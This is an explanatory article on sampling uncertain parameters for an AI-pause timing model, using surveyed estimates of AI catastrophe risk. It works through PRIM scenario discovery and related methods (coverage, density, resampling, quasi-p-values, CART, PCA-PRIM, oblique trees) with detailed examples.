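The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of forecaster. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds gave risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants.

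### The transition risk today

Estimates of q0 span nearly the whole range from zero to one. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates refer to extinction and others to a loss of control over society. Gan uses a figure of 75% for development at full speed, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and describes it as a judgement.

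Debate has not narrowed the range. Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Language models agree with one another much more closely than the researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models given the researchers' survey question had a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Using that band as the range for q0 would be a mistake, because models trained on much the same text are likely to give similar answers whether or not the answers are right.

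Forecasts of smaller harms are also a poor substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters thought a harm of this size slightly more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they had put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than experts had.

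Also, q0 is the risk of a transition made today, but these people estimate something different. A forecast of catastrophe by some future date usually allows for safety work done in the meantime and for the possibility that no transition happens. If someone says 10% and expects the transition in ten years, with r = 0.1 until then, the matching q0 is 27%. If the same person thinks there is only an even chance of a transition, the risk given a transition is 20%, and q0 is 54%. Most published figures therefore probably understate q0, but correcting them requires knowing each forecaster's other assumptions.

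### The speed of safety progress

Nobody has measured r, because that would require measuring the transition risk on at least two dates, and nobody knows how to measure it at all. Tests may show that newer AI systems misbehave less often, but converting that into a change in the probability of catastrophe takes a further judgement. Binder assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom assumes a range of yearly reductions, and the safety productivity in Gan's model is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

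The true value of r could even be negative. Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire, including continued progress in chips and algorithms, which could make AI advance explosively once the pause ends, and a shift of the work to less scrupulous developers. If waiting raised the transition risk by 2% a year, a risk of 50% would grow to 61% in ten years. With V very large, any wait is then worse than launching at once. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously should run a separate batch of futures with negative r, because sampling only positive values would miss it.

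### How wide to make the ranges

A parameter's range should extend beyond the values the analyst finds credible, because leaving out a plausible future is a worse mistake than including an implausible one. People can examine failures in implausible futures and dismiss them, but no later step will find a failure in a future that was never generated. Bostrom similarly includes what he calls "perhaps unrealistically extreme values" in his tables, to give a sense of the full space.

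For example, with a starting risk of 50%, r = 0.03, a very large V and a regret limit of 0.05, the ten-year wait fails because it is too short if h is below 0.0077, and because it is too long if h is above 0.034. An analyst who trusts Bostrom's figure of 0.025 might sample h up to 0.03 to leave a margin. Every failure in the sample would then be a wait that was too short, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the policy never waits too long for these values of q0 and r. A slightly wider range would have included failures of both kinds.

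The following ranges are wide enough for the worked example:

| Unknown | Range | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.0001 to 0.05 | logarithmic | extinction forecasts at the low end, death rates at the high end |
| q0 | 0.01 to 0.99 | ordinary | conflicting judgements |
| r | 0.001 to 1 | logarithmic | no measurements |

V stays very large here, though a fuller analysis would vary it too.

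Some of the estimates above lie outside these limits, but including them would change little. With r = 0.03 and a starting risk of 50%, cutting h from 0.0001 to 0.00003 raises the regret of the ten-year wait only from 0.35 to 0.36. A starting risk below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point. At r = 1, ten years of waiting remove nearly all the transition risk, so a faster rate would make almost no difference.

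### Drawing the futures

A grid is the most obvious way to fill the ranges, but the number of futures it requires grows exponentially with the number of uncertain factors. With ten values per factor, three factors require 1,000 futures, and the 14 in the Colorado water study would require 100 trillion.

Random sampling avoids this by drawing each value independently, but leaves gaps and clumps. With only ten draws, there is a 35% chance that a given tenth of a parameter's range receives none. Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. To make 1,000 futures, the computer cuts each parameter's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from every slice, and shuffles each parameter's values before combining them. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, note that this generally gives less variable results than random sampling. However, Latin hypercube sampling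 guarantees even coverage only of each parameter separately. The corner where h is in its top tenth and r in its bottom tenth will still contain only about ten of the 1,000 futures, sometimes fewer.

Published studies have often used samples of about this size. The early climate-policy study used 1,611 combinations of parameters, and the Colorado and forestry studies used 1,000 scenarios each. Whether that is enough depends on how finely one divides the results. If a region contains 50 sampled futures and the strategy fails in half of them, the standard error of that share is seven percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for a hundred times as many futures.

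Generating a large sample is slow when each simulation run takes hours. Arzamasov and Böhm train a fast statistical model on a small number of runs and use it to label many more points, which reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average. The timing formulas are quick enough to evaluate without this method, but a simulation of competing developers and regulators might require it.

### Why the share of failures is not a probability

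The share of futures in which the policy fails depends on how the analyst drew the sample, so a policy that fails in half of all futures does not necessarily have a 50% chance of failure. If the computer draws h evenly between 0.0001 and 0.05, about 80% of the futures have a hazard above 0.01. If it draws h evenly on a logarithmic scale over the same range, so that each tenfold increase gets the same number of futures, about 26% do.

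For a ten-year wait with r = 0.03 and a 50% starting risk, the box "h above 0.01" can serve as a rough description of the futures in which the wait is too long.

| Result | h drawn evenly | h drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the wait fails | 48% | 76% |
| Density of the box (share of its futures that fail) | 41% | 25% |
| Coverage of the box (share of all failures inside it) | 68% | 8% |

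The policy, the model and the true boundaries at 0.0077 and 0.034 are the same in both samples, but most failures in the first come from waiting too long, and almost all in the second come from not waiting long enough. Someone who read only the percentages might shorten the delay after seeing the first sample and lengthen it after seeing the second.

Neither 48% nor 76% has to match anyone's probability of failure. For these values of q0 and r, someone sure that h is below 0.001 should regard failure as certain, while someone sure that h is 0.025 should regard it as impossible.

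A logarithmic scale is still the better choice for sampling h, because it gives both moral views enough futures to examine. Of 1,000 futures drawn evenly, only about 18 have h below 0.001, where all the extinction forecasts lie, compared with about 370 of 1,000 drawn on a logarithmic scale.

### Whether a range is a prior in disguise

Critics can object that this approach only hides the probabilities, because drawing values evenly from a range looks the same as assuming that every value in it is equally likely and that no other value is possible. Arzamasov and Böhm describe even sampling as the convention under deep uncertainty, but it is not neutral, since the result depends on which quantity the analyst samples evenly.

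Drawing a parameter evenly from its range is itself an assumption, because the results depend on how the parameter is expressed. For example, Bostrom states safety progress as the fraction g by which the risk falls each year and converts it to a rate with r = -ln(1 - g). If g runs from 1% to 99%, r runs from 0.01 to 4.6. Drawing g evenly puts r above 1 in 37% of futures, while drawing r evenly puts it above 1 in 78%.

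The usual defence is that the sample only determines where to look for failures, and that people can apply their own probabilities once the failures are mapped. To do this, they weight each future by the probability they assign to it, divided by the probability with which the computer drew it. For example, weighting each future in proportion to h converts the logarithmic sample of h into an even one, so a future at 0.04 counts 40 times as much as one at 0.001. The failure share then falls from 76% to 48% without new runs. People who cannot supply a full set of probabilities can instead ask for break-even odds, the probability of a failure region at which two policies are equally good.

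Reweighting answers most of the objection. But it cannot add futures from outside the range, so the limits of the range are a stronger assumption than the sampling scale. It also gives unreliable results in a thinly sampled region, because a few futures then carry most of the weight. And an algorithm that searches for regions with a high share of failures depends on the sample it receives, so the boxes themselves may differ as well as their percentages. For this reason, it is worth running the search on samples drawn both ways and checking whether the limits of the boxes move.

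## Finding the failure regions with PRIM

Running a delay policy through every future and marking each one as a pass or a failure produces a list too long to read. Analysts usually reduce it to a few simple conditions with PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which comes from *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999). A bump is a region of the inputs where some output is unusually high on average.

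*Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) traces PRIM's adaptation for policy analysis to Lempert, Bryant and Bankes, who applied it in 2008 to outcomes that take only two values. If every failure counts as 1 and every pass as 0, the average in a region is the share of its futures in which the policy fails, so a bump is a region where the policy usually fails. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) developed the approach further and gave the analyst a larger part in choosing the result.

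### Peeling, pasting and covering

PRIM starts with everything and cuts away what it doesn't need.

1. Begin with a box that contains all the futures.
2. For each parameter, mark two thin slices of the box: the futures with the lowest values of that parameter, and those with the highest. Each slice holds a fixed fraction of the futures still in the box, usually 5% or 10%. This is the peeling fraction. Nine parameters give 18 candidate slices.
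3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the remaining box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box reaches a minimum size, and keep a record of every box along the way.
5. Choose one of these boxes and try to enlarge it, one side at a time, for as long as its share of failures does not fall. This step is called pasting.
6. Take the futures in the finished box out of the data and start again on the rest, to look for a second box. This step is called covering.

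PRIM is called "patient" because it cuts away only a small slice of the data at a time. With a peeling fraction of 5%, it needs about 58 cuts to shrink a box to 5% of the sample. A method that roughly halves the data each time, such as the decision-tree algorithm CART, needs four or five. A bad cut in PRIM therefore does little harm, and many chances remain to make better ones.

Pasting loosens limits that peeling has made too tight. Later cuts can make an early cut unnecessary, because the early cut was made when the box still included a wide range of the other parameters. However, Arzamasov and Böhm note that many studies compare versions of PRIM by their peeling alone, and their experiments suggest that leaving out pasting makes no significant difference.

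### Coverage, density and interpretability

Suppose the sample contains F failures, and a box B contains N_B futures, of which F_B are failures. Then

coverage = F_B / F

density = F_B / N_B

Machine learning researchers call these quantities recall and precision. When there are several boxes, the analyst counts each future that lies in any of them once, even if it lies in more than one.

Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A box around the whole sample has 100% coverage, but its density is only the overall failure rate, so it doesn't help explain the failures. A box around a single failing future has 100% density but almost no coverage. A useful box needs a fair amount of both. When coverage is low, the policy often fails for reasons the box leaves out, and when density is low, the policy succeeds in many of the futures inside the box.

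Interpretability has no agreed formula. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) treats it as decreasing with the number of boxes and the number of parameters they restrict. A box that limits two parameters can be described in one sentence, which a minister is more likely to remember than the paragraph needed for a box that limits eight. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use at most three or four regions, each based on two or three uncertainties.

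These three aims conflict, and Bryant points out that no all-purpose formula exists for combining them. Kwakkel (2018) observes in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM optimizes for density alone, and that the analyst considers coverage and interpretability only afterwards, when choosing one of the boxes PRIM has recorded. Plotting each box's coverage against its density gives a trade-off curve to choose from.

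### One hundred futures by hand

The ten-year wait is simple enough to work through by hand. As before, the transition risk starts at 50% and the post-transition value is very large. The wait fails if it gives a lower chance of success than the 50% from launching at once.

This example uses a grid instead of a random sample. Its rows are ten background hazards, from 0.0025 to 0.0475 in steps of 0.005, and its columns are ten risk-reduction rates, from 0.01 to 0.19 in steps of 0.02. Of the 100 futures, 19 fail. In the column r = 0.01, the wait fails at the eight highest hazards. In the next four columns it fails at the five, three, two and one highest hazards, and from r = 0.11 upwards it never fails. The failures form a ragged triangle in the corner where safety progress is slow and the background hazard is high.

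On a grid, the thinnest possible slice is a whole row or column. The peeling below also modifies the rule in step 3 by removing the slice that gives the largest gain in density per future removed.

PRIM's first seven cuts remove the two lowest hazards and the five highest risk-reduction rates, which contain no failures. This leaves all 19 failures in a box of 40 futures, a density of 47.5%. Every later cut removes at least one failure. Removing the column r = 0.09 takes away eight futures, one of them a failure, and raises the density to 56.3%, a gain of 1.09 percentage points per future removed. Removing the row h = 0.0125 instead would take away five futures, also including one failure, and gain only 0.79 points per future, so PRIM removes the column. The same comparison favours a column at every later step, which produces the following boxes.

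| Limits of the box | Failures | Futures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 100 | 100% | 19% |
| r below 0.10, h above 0.01 | 19 | 40 | 100% | 48% |
| r below 0.08, h above 0.01 | 18 | 32 | 95% | 56% |
| r below 0.06, h above 0.01 | 16 | 24 | 84% | 67% |
| r below 0.04, h above 0.01 | 13 | 16 | 68% | 81% |
| r below 0.02, h above 0.01 | 8 | 8 | 42% | 100% |

The box limits are halfway between neighbouring grid values. Pasting changes none of these boxes, because putting back any adjacent row or column would lower the density. Pasting would help if peeling had gone too far. For example, all six futures in a box with r below 0.02 and h above 0.02 are failures, and pasting would extend the box downwards to recover two more failures without including any passes.

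One way to choose which box to report is to compare how many failures and passes each cut removes. The cut from 40 futures to 32 removes one failure and seven passes. The next cut, to 24, removes two failures and six passes, the cut to 16 removes three and five, and the cut to 8 removes five and three. The box of 24 is a reasonable place to stop, since it is the last one reached by a cut that removed at least three passes for each failure lost. In this box, the risk-reduction rate is below 0.06 and the background hazard is above 0.01, and the ten-year wait tends to do worse than launching at once. The box contains 84% of all the failures, and about two thirds of the futures in it are failures.

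Someone who cared more about missing a danger than about false alarms would choose the box of 40. Even when people agree on how to weigh coverage against density, more than one box may be equally good. The box with r below 0.08 and h above 0.02 also holds 16 failures in 24 futures, so it has the same coverage and density as the reported box. It also has the same number of limits, but it would lead a reader to worry about a background hazard of 2% a year instead of 1%. The analyst should probably show both.

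### Looking for a second box

The box of 24 leaves out three failures, which occur at rates of 0.07 and 0.09 and the highest hazards. To look for them, the analyst deletes the 24 futures and peels the remaining 76. If a box must contain at least five futures, this second search ends at r between 0.06 and 0.10 and h above 0.035, where three of six futures fail. Together the two boxes cover every failure with a density of 63%. But the second box adds another sentence to the description to cover three futures next to the first box, and the original box of 40 would have covered them more simply.

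Covering is more useful when failures occur in separate places. For example, under a regret limit, the ten-year wait fails at low hazards because it is too short and at high hazards because it is too long. A single box covering both groups would also include all the passes between them. PRIM can inadvertently join separate regions in one box in this way, a known weakness that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) list in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*.

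With a delay policy, the analyst can tell the two kinds of failure apart, so they can easily avoid this problem by labelling each future "too short", "too long" or "pass" and running PRIM once for each kind of failure. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe such separate searches as common practice when outcomes fall into several classes. However, the resulting boxes can overlap, because each search ignores the other labels. A future in the overlap then has two conflicting explanations, which would matter for a delay policy because one box is a reason to lengthen the wait and the other is a reason to shorten it.

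### A better box that peeling misses

PRIM makes the best available cut at each step without considering later cuts. In the 100-future example, this makes it miss a better box. Its peeling sequence includes a box with r below 0.04 and h above 0.01, where 13 of 16 futures are failures. The box with r below 0.06 and h above 0.025 has 13 failures in 15 futures, so its coverage is the same but its density is 87% instead of 81%.

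PRIM could get from the box of 24 to the better box in three cuts, by removing the rows h = 0.0125, 0.0175 and 0.0225, each of which now contains two passes and one failure. Removing the first of these rows gains 1.59 percentage points of density per future removed, while removing the column r = 0.05 gains 1.82, so PRIM removes the column. Removing all three rows together would have gained 2.22 points per future, but PRIM compares only single slices.

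Pasting can't recover the better box either. Starting from the box with 13 failures in 16 futures, it would first have to restore the column r = 0.05. That would lower the density to 67%, and pasting doesn't allow steps that lower the density.

The difference of one future is trivial, but the two boxes imply different advice. In one, failure depends mostly on very slow safety progress, while in the other a high background hazard matters more. With many parameters, nobody would notice such a miss by eye. One precaution is to run PRIM repeatedly on different subsets of the parameters, which produces more boxes to compare. The EMA Workbench, a software package for exploratory modelling, has a function for this in its PRIM module. The module's documentation, EMA Workbench's *prim*, attributes it to later work by Kwakkel.

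### Why uneven slices distort the search

Friedman and Fisher's simplest criterion, used in step 3, is to choose the slice whose removal leaves the densest box. This compares slices fairly when they are all the same size, as they nearly are when the parameters are continuous and the peeling fraction is fixed. When sizes differ, the criterion can favor larger slices, because removing more futures can raise the density more even if each future removed contributes less.

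Categorical inputs cause the worst trouble. A delay model might include a yes-or-no parameter for whether a rival developer exists. The smallest slice that PRIM can remove along that parameter is all the runs with one of the two values, perhaps half the sample, and PRIM has to compare it with slices of 5% along a continuous input. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 model runs, 30 of them of interest, that vary one continuous input and one input with three categories. The original criterion removes an entire category, including five of the runs of interest, although removing a thin slice along the continuous input would have been better.

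A grid causes the same distortion even though its parameters are numerical. In the 100-future example, an empty row and an empty column tie for the first cut. If the algorithm removes the column, the original criterion leads it to remove the other empty columns next, leaving a box of five columns and ten rows with 19 failures in 50 futures. Each row now contains five futures and each column ten. Removing one of the two rows without failures would raise the density from 38% to 42%. But removing the column r = 0.09, which contains a failure, raises it to 45%, so the algorithm removes that column and loses the failure. It makes similar mistakes at the next steps, and by the time 16 failures are left, the box holds 30 futures instead of 24, which gives a density of 53% instead of 67%.

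The correction is to divide the gain in density by the number of futures removed. If d(B) is the density of the current box, d(B - b) its density after losing slice b, and n(b) the number of futures in the slice, the three criteria are:

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Original | d(B - b) |
| Gain per future removed | (d(B - b) - d(B)) / n(b) |
| Same, weighted by what remains | n(B - b) (d(B - b) - d(B)) / n(b) |

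In the box of 50, removing the column gains 0.70 percentage points per future removed and removing the empty row gains 0.84, so PRIM removes the row under the corrected criterion. With this criterion, it reaches the same box of 40 regardless of how the first tie is broken.

Friedman and Fisher had suggested both alternatives, but nobody had systematically tested them for scenario discovery until Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared them with the original on three published problems. On a biofuel problem with nine continuous inputs, the original and the first alternative gave practically identical boxes. They also differed little on 286 runs of a world economic model with integer inputs. On the third problem, a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain inputs of mixed types and 20,000 runs, both alternatives found boxes with better coverage and density than the original did. The original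 criterion had kept cutting along the categorical inputs, which left large gaps in its trade-off curve. This is good evidence for making one of the alternatives the default, although only one of the three problems showed a large benefit.

The last criterion in the table is simpler than it looks. A little algebra reduces it to the density of the box minus the density of the slice, so it always removes the slice with the smallest share of failures. At the box of 24, the row h = 0.0125 is one third failures and the column r = 0.05 is three eighths, so this criterion removes the row. It goes on to find the better box of 13 failures in 15 futures, and after that a box of ten failures in ten, which beats the eight in eight that the other criterion ends with. (It meets a tie at the box of 32, but both routes lead to the same place.)

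Results from 100 futures do not establish that this criterion is always better. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found no clear winner between the two alternatives on the European data, and the criterion still looks only one step ahead. They report that Friedman and Fisher advised running both and keeping the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density.

### The exact boundary

For this simple model, the analyst doesn't need to search at all. A wait of T years does worse than launching at once when

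e^(-hT) (1 - q0 e^(-rT)) < 1 - q0

Taking logarithms and solving for the background hazard gives the boundary between passing and failing:

h = (1/T) ln[(1 - q0 e^(-rT)) / (1 - q0)]

The wait fails whenever the hazard is above this value. For a ten-year wait and a starting risk of 50%, the boundary explains the counts in the grid:

| Risk-reduction rate r | Hazard at the boundary | Failures among the ten hazards |
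|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0091 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0.0230 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0332 | 3 |
| 0.07 | 0.0408 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 0.0466 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.0511 | 0 |

When safety progress is very slow, the boundary is close to h = r, so the wait fails roughly when the background danger exceeds the rate at which the transition becomes safer. The curve flattens as r increases, because ten years of fast progress already remove most of the transition risk, leaving less to gain from faster progress. The curve never rises above 0.069, because at any higher hazard the chance of surviving ten years is below 50%, which no amount of safety progress can offset.

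The reported box is a rectangle that approximates this curve, and it is wrong in two places. Near its corner of low hazard and relatively fast progress, it includes futures in which waiting does well. At h = 0.0125 and r = 0.05, for example, waiting gives a 61% chance of success, compared with 50% from launching at once. The box also leaves out some futures in which waiting fails, such as h = 0.0475 and r = 0.07, where it gives a 47% chance of success. More futures would not remove these errors, because the box describes a curve with straight sides parallel to the axes. Over the whole area that the grid represents, the box still covers 84% of the failing region, and 69% of the box fails. An extension called PCA-PRIM rotates the axes before peeling, which can help with a slanted boundary but makes the limits harder to put into words.

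The formula also shows that the box depends on the starting risk, which the grid held fixed at 50%. At r = 0.03, the boundary hazard is 0.0063 if the transition risk starts at 20%, and 0.071 if it starts at 80%. The box "h above 0.01 and r below 0.06" could therefore be badly wrong if a planner applies it to a different starting risk.

PRIM is unnecessary for this model with only two parameters. It took many cuts to approximate a curve that one line of algebra gives exactly, so an analyst should simply draw the curve. Adding the starting risk as a third parameter only means drawing several curves. Even without a formula, a scatter plot of passes and failures would show the triangle.

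### When there are too many parameters to plot

An algorithm is needed only when there are more parameters than a person can plot. Nine parameters give 36 pairs to plot, and the 46 inputs of the European energy model give 1,035. Looking through that many plots would be tedious, and a person could still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, because each plot shows only two of them. A more realistic model of a delayed transition could easily reach this size. It might have separate hazards for war, pandemics and unauthorised development, several phases of safety progress, and a chance that the pause collapses early. It would probably be a simulation with no formula for the boundary between success and failure.

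In a 2010 example of a search at that scale, Bryant and Lempert studied a policy requiring the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The policy failed if its economic cost was unacceptably high. They sampled nine uncertain factors to create 882 futures, and the policy failed in 89 of them. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on their data with a peeling fraction of 10%.

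If PRIM runs to the end, it produces a box in which all 45 futures are failures. But this box covers only 51% of the failures and restricts six of the nine factors. An earlier box on the trade-off curve has four limits and contains 87 futures, 67 of which are failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 77%. The limit on biofuel production cost contributes little. Dropping it adds eight futures, one of which is a failure, so coverage rises to 76% and density falls to 72%.

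The remaining three limits are simple enough for people to discuss. The policy is too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the fallback source of biomass is costly, and demand for transport barely responds to price. A second search of the 787 futures left over finds no box that meets the tutorial's threshold, so the other 21 failures have no simple description. PRIM generated the candidates, but a person decided where to stop on the curve and which limit to drop, and another analyst could reasonably have chosen differently.

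ter Horst and colleagues identify the EMA Workbench, which is written in Python, as the most widely used software for PRIM. By default it peels and pastes 5% at a time, does not let a box shrink below 5% of the futures, and measures the gain in density per amount of data removed. After finding a box, it can delete the futures inside, as in step 6, or keep them and relabel their failures as passes. Relabelling discourages a second box from overlapping the first, since the overlap then counts against its density.

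The main alternative is sdtoolkit, which Bryant wrote for R. PRIM already reported the share of the data inside each box, and sdtoolkit added coverage statistics and a trade-off curve. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen noted in 2016 that it did not support categorical inputs. The guide Uncertain Futures also lists prim, a general-purpose R package that is not interactive. Different programs can return slightly different limits for the same data. The EMA Workbench tutorial's figures differ a little from those Bryant and Lempert published because the two programs use different peeling criteria and break ties differently, but the overall conclusions are the same. An analyst who publishes a box should therefore state the software, the peeling fraction and the criterion along with the limits.

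## Checking whether the failure regions are real

A box from PRIM can mislead because the sample was too small, the true failure region isn't box-shaped, some of the futures inside the box are impossible, or the model leaves out something important. Statistical checks are the easiest to run, but they detect only the problem of a small sample.

### Rerunning the search on half the futures

Resampling shows whether PRIM would have picked the same parameters from slightly different data. The EMA Workbench draws a random half of the futures, runs PRIM on it, and finds the new box closest to the original in coverage and the one closest in density. It records which parameters each box limits and repeats the process ten times. A limit worth reporting should appear in nearly every repeat.

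The EMA Workbench tutorial does this for the four-limit box in the American biofuel study. The supply of cheap biomass, the price of the fallback source and the response of demand to price appeared in all ten repeats, and the production cost of biofuel appeared in nine. Two parameters outside the box, fuel yield from biomass and electricity co-production, appeared in two repeats each. The analyst would have had good reason to distrust the box if it had relied on either of them.

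Resampling is a fairly lenient check. The halves all come from the same 882 futures, so an accidental pattern in the full sample will often recur in them.

### Testing whether a limit could be due to chance

Bryant and Lempert's quasi-p-value measures how much each limit contributes. The analyst removes one limit, keeps the others, and calculates p, the share of futures in the enlarged box that fail. If the original box held T futures, of which H failed, the quasi-p-value is the probability of getting at least H failures in T random draws that each fail with probability p. Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim* implements this as a one-sided binomial test. A small value means the limit concentrates failures more than chance would.

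Without the limit on production cost, 72% of the futures in the biofuel box are failures. At that rate, 87 random futures would include at least 67 failures, the number in the original box, about 16% of the time. The tutorial therefore drops the limit, although it recurred in nine repeats out of ten. For the limit on cheap biomass, the corresponding probability is about five in a million. The two checks can disagree because resampling measures how regularly PRIM makes a cut, while the quasi-p-value tests whether the cut raises the share of failures by more than chance would explain.

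These p-values are called "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that someone chose the limit before seeing the data, whereas PRIM selects each limit because it raises the density in that data. A low quasi-p-value is therefore weaker evidence than an equally low ordinary p-value.

A high quasi-p-value doesn't prove that a parameter is irrelevant either. The box reported for the ten-year wait, with r below 0.06 and h above 0.01, contains 16 failures in 24 futures. Removing the limit on r gives 19 failures in 80 futures and a quasi-p-value of about one in 100,000. Removing the limit on h gives 16 failures in 30 and a quasi-p-value of 13%. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would therefore drop h, the background hazard, from the description. That would be a mistake, because with no background hazard the wait can never do worse than launching at once. The sample is too small for the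 test. With ten times as many futures in the same proportions, the quasi-p-value for h would fall below one in 10,000.

### Trying the box on fresh futures

A more direct check is to generate new futures that were not used in the search and measure coverage and density again. PRIM selects boxes that score well in its own sample, so the original figures tend to be too high. For example, the smallest box for the ten-year wait, with r below 0.02 and h above 0.01, contained eight futures, and the wait failed in all of them. Across the whole region the box describes, the wait fails in about 96% of cases, and a drop that small is harmless. If the density fell most of the way back to the overall failure rate, the box would mostly reflect noise in the original sample.

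The exact limits of a box deserve much less trust than its general location. Arzamasov and Böhm tested their boxes on 10,000 fresh points per problem and also proposed a measure called consistency. For two boxes found in separate samples of the same problem, consistency is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. Averaged over 33 test problems, the consistency of ordinary PRIM was only 43% with samples of 400 futures and 47% with 1,600. The two equally good boxes for the ten-year wait, one with h above 0.01 and the other above 0.02, have a consistency of 60%.

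PRIM also tends to limit parameters that have no effect. On problems where some inputs were irrelevant, Arzamasov and Böhm found that it restricted about 2.8 too many parameters with 400 futures, and 2.2 too many with 1,600. This can happen by chance. Suppose 8% of 400 futures are failures and PRIM considers a slice of 20 along an irrelevant parameter. The slice will contain no failures about 19% of the time, and PRIM may then remove it. Such accidents become more common when there are more parameters to slice along, and as the box shrinks and each slice contains fewer futures.

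### When the region is not a box

Testing a box on fresh futures cannot show that the box has the wrong shape. The box of 24 keeps its density over the whole area it describes, so it does very well on the test, even though its straight sides fit the curved failure boundary badly. On a scatter plot, the poor fit appears as errors clustered along one edge or in one corner of the box.

One alternative is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It splits the whole sample in two, using the parameter and value that best separate failures from passes, then splits each part again until the parts are small or consist almost entirely of failures or of passes. The failure region is made up of all the final parts in which most cases are failures. Like PRIM, CART cuts only parallel to the axes. It can follow a sloping boundary in steps by combining several small boxes, but each step adds another condition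 to the description.

CART did worse than PRIM on the biofuel data. The tutorial's tree divides the futures into eight parts, only one of which contains mostly failures. That part has 61% coverage and 64% density, compared with 76% and 72% for PRIM's final box. None of the eight parts is defined by a limit on the supply of cheap biomass, although PRIM used that limit in every repeat.

PCA-PRIM rotates the axes before applying PRIM's peeling. It aligns them with the spread of the failures using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Boxes in the rotated space become tilted boxes in the original one. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025) cites a report by PCA-PRIM's inventors that it improved the F1 score, a combined measure of coverage and density, by 37% on artificial problems and 16% on a policy model. However, PCA-PRIM applies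 a single rotation everywhere, so it can't follow a boundary that changes direction. It also sets conditions on weighted sums of parameters, and a sum that mixes war risk, research budgets and chip prices is hard to interpret. Kwakkel's version lets the analyst rotate only within chosen groups of parameters, which helps keep the sums meaningful.

Oblique decision trees go further by choosing a new direction for each split. A sloping rule can separate a delay policy's failures from its passes very well. On the grid of 100 futures, the line h = 0.013 + 0.4r, drawn by hand, has 17 of the 19 failures and no passes above it, while the reported box contained 16 failures and eight passes.

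A simpler remedy is to give PRIM a better parameter. What matters for the ten-year wait is mostly how large the background hazard is compared with the speed of safety progress, so the analyst can add the ratio h/r to the data. The single condition that h/r exceeds 0.6 picks out 21 futures, 18 of them failures. That gives 95% coverage and 86% density with one limit instead of two. It is also easy to put into words: the wait fails when the yearly danger is more than about 60% of the rate at which the transition becomes safer. (The figure of 60% applies only to this wait and this starting risk.)

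### A benchmark of the alternatives

Researchers had mostly compared these methods on problems they chose themselves, which made the results hard to combine. Ter Horst and colleagues designed a standard set of tests with eight artificial failure regions, five in two dimensions and three in three, including a tilted rectangle, a barbell, a star and a saddle. Because the boundaries are known, an analyst can see exactly where a method goes wrong. To imitate the messy results of real simulations, the tests blur each boundary by relabelling some points outside it as failures, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. An analyst can also add irrelevant parameters, up to a total of 30 dimensions.

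The published comparison of HHCART(D) with PRIM and CART covered only a small part of this design. It used the tilted rectangle and the barbell, both in two dimensions, with 10,000 points and one moderate level of blurring. HHCART(D) is an oblique tree method that ter Horst had selected from six candidates in earlier tests on the artificial shapes. At each split, it finds the direction in which the points of each class vary most, lines the data up with that direction by reflecting it, and looks for the best straight cut. It uses this cut only if it is better than the best cut on a single variable.

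| Shape | Method | Coverage | Density | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that HHCART(D) did not outperform PRIM and CART. Their conclusion depends heavily on interpretability. On the F1 score, HHCART(D) does slightly better than both on the rectangle (0.82, against 0.79 for PRIM and 0.77 for CART) and matches CART on the barbell. But it never found the four sloping lines that define the rectangle, and it described the barbell with four inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of both parameters. The likely reasons are that it tests only a few directions at each split and chooses splits one at a time.

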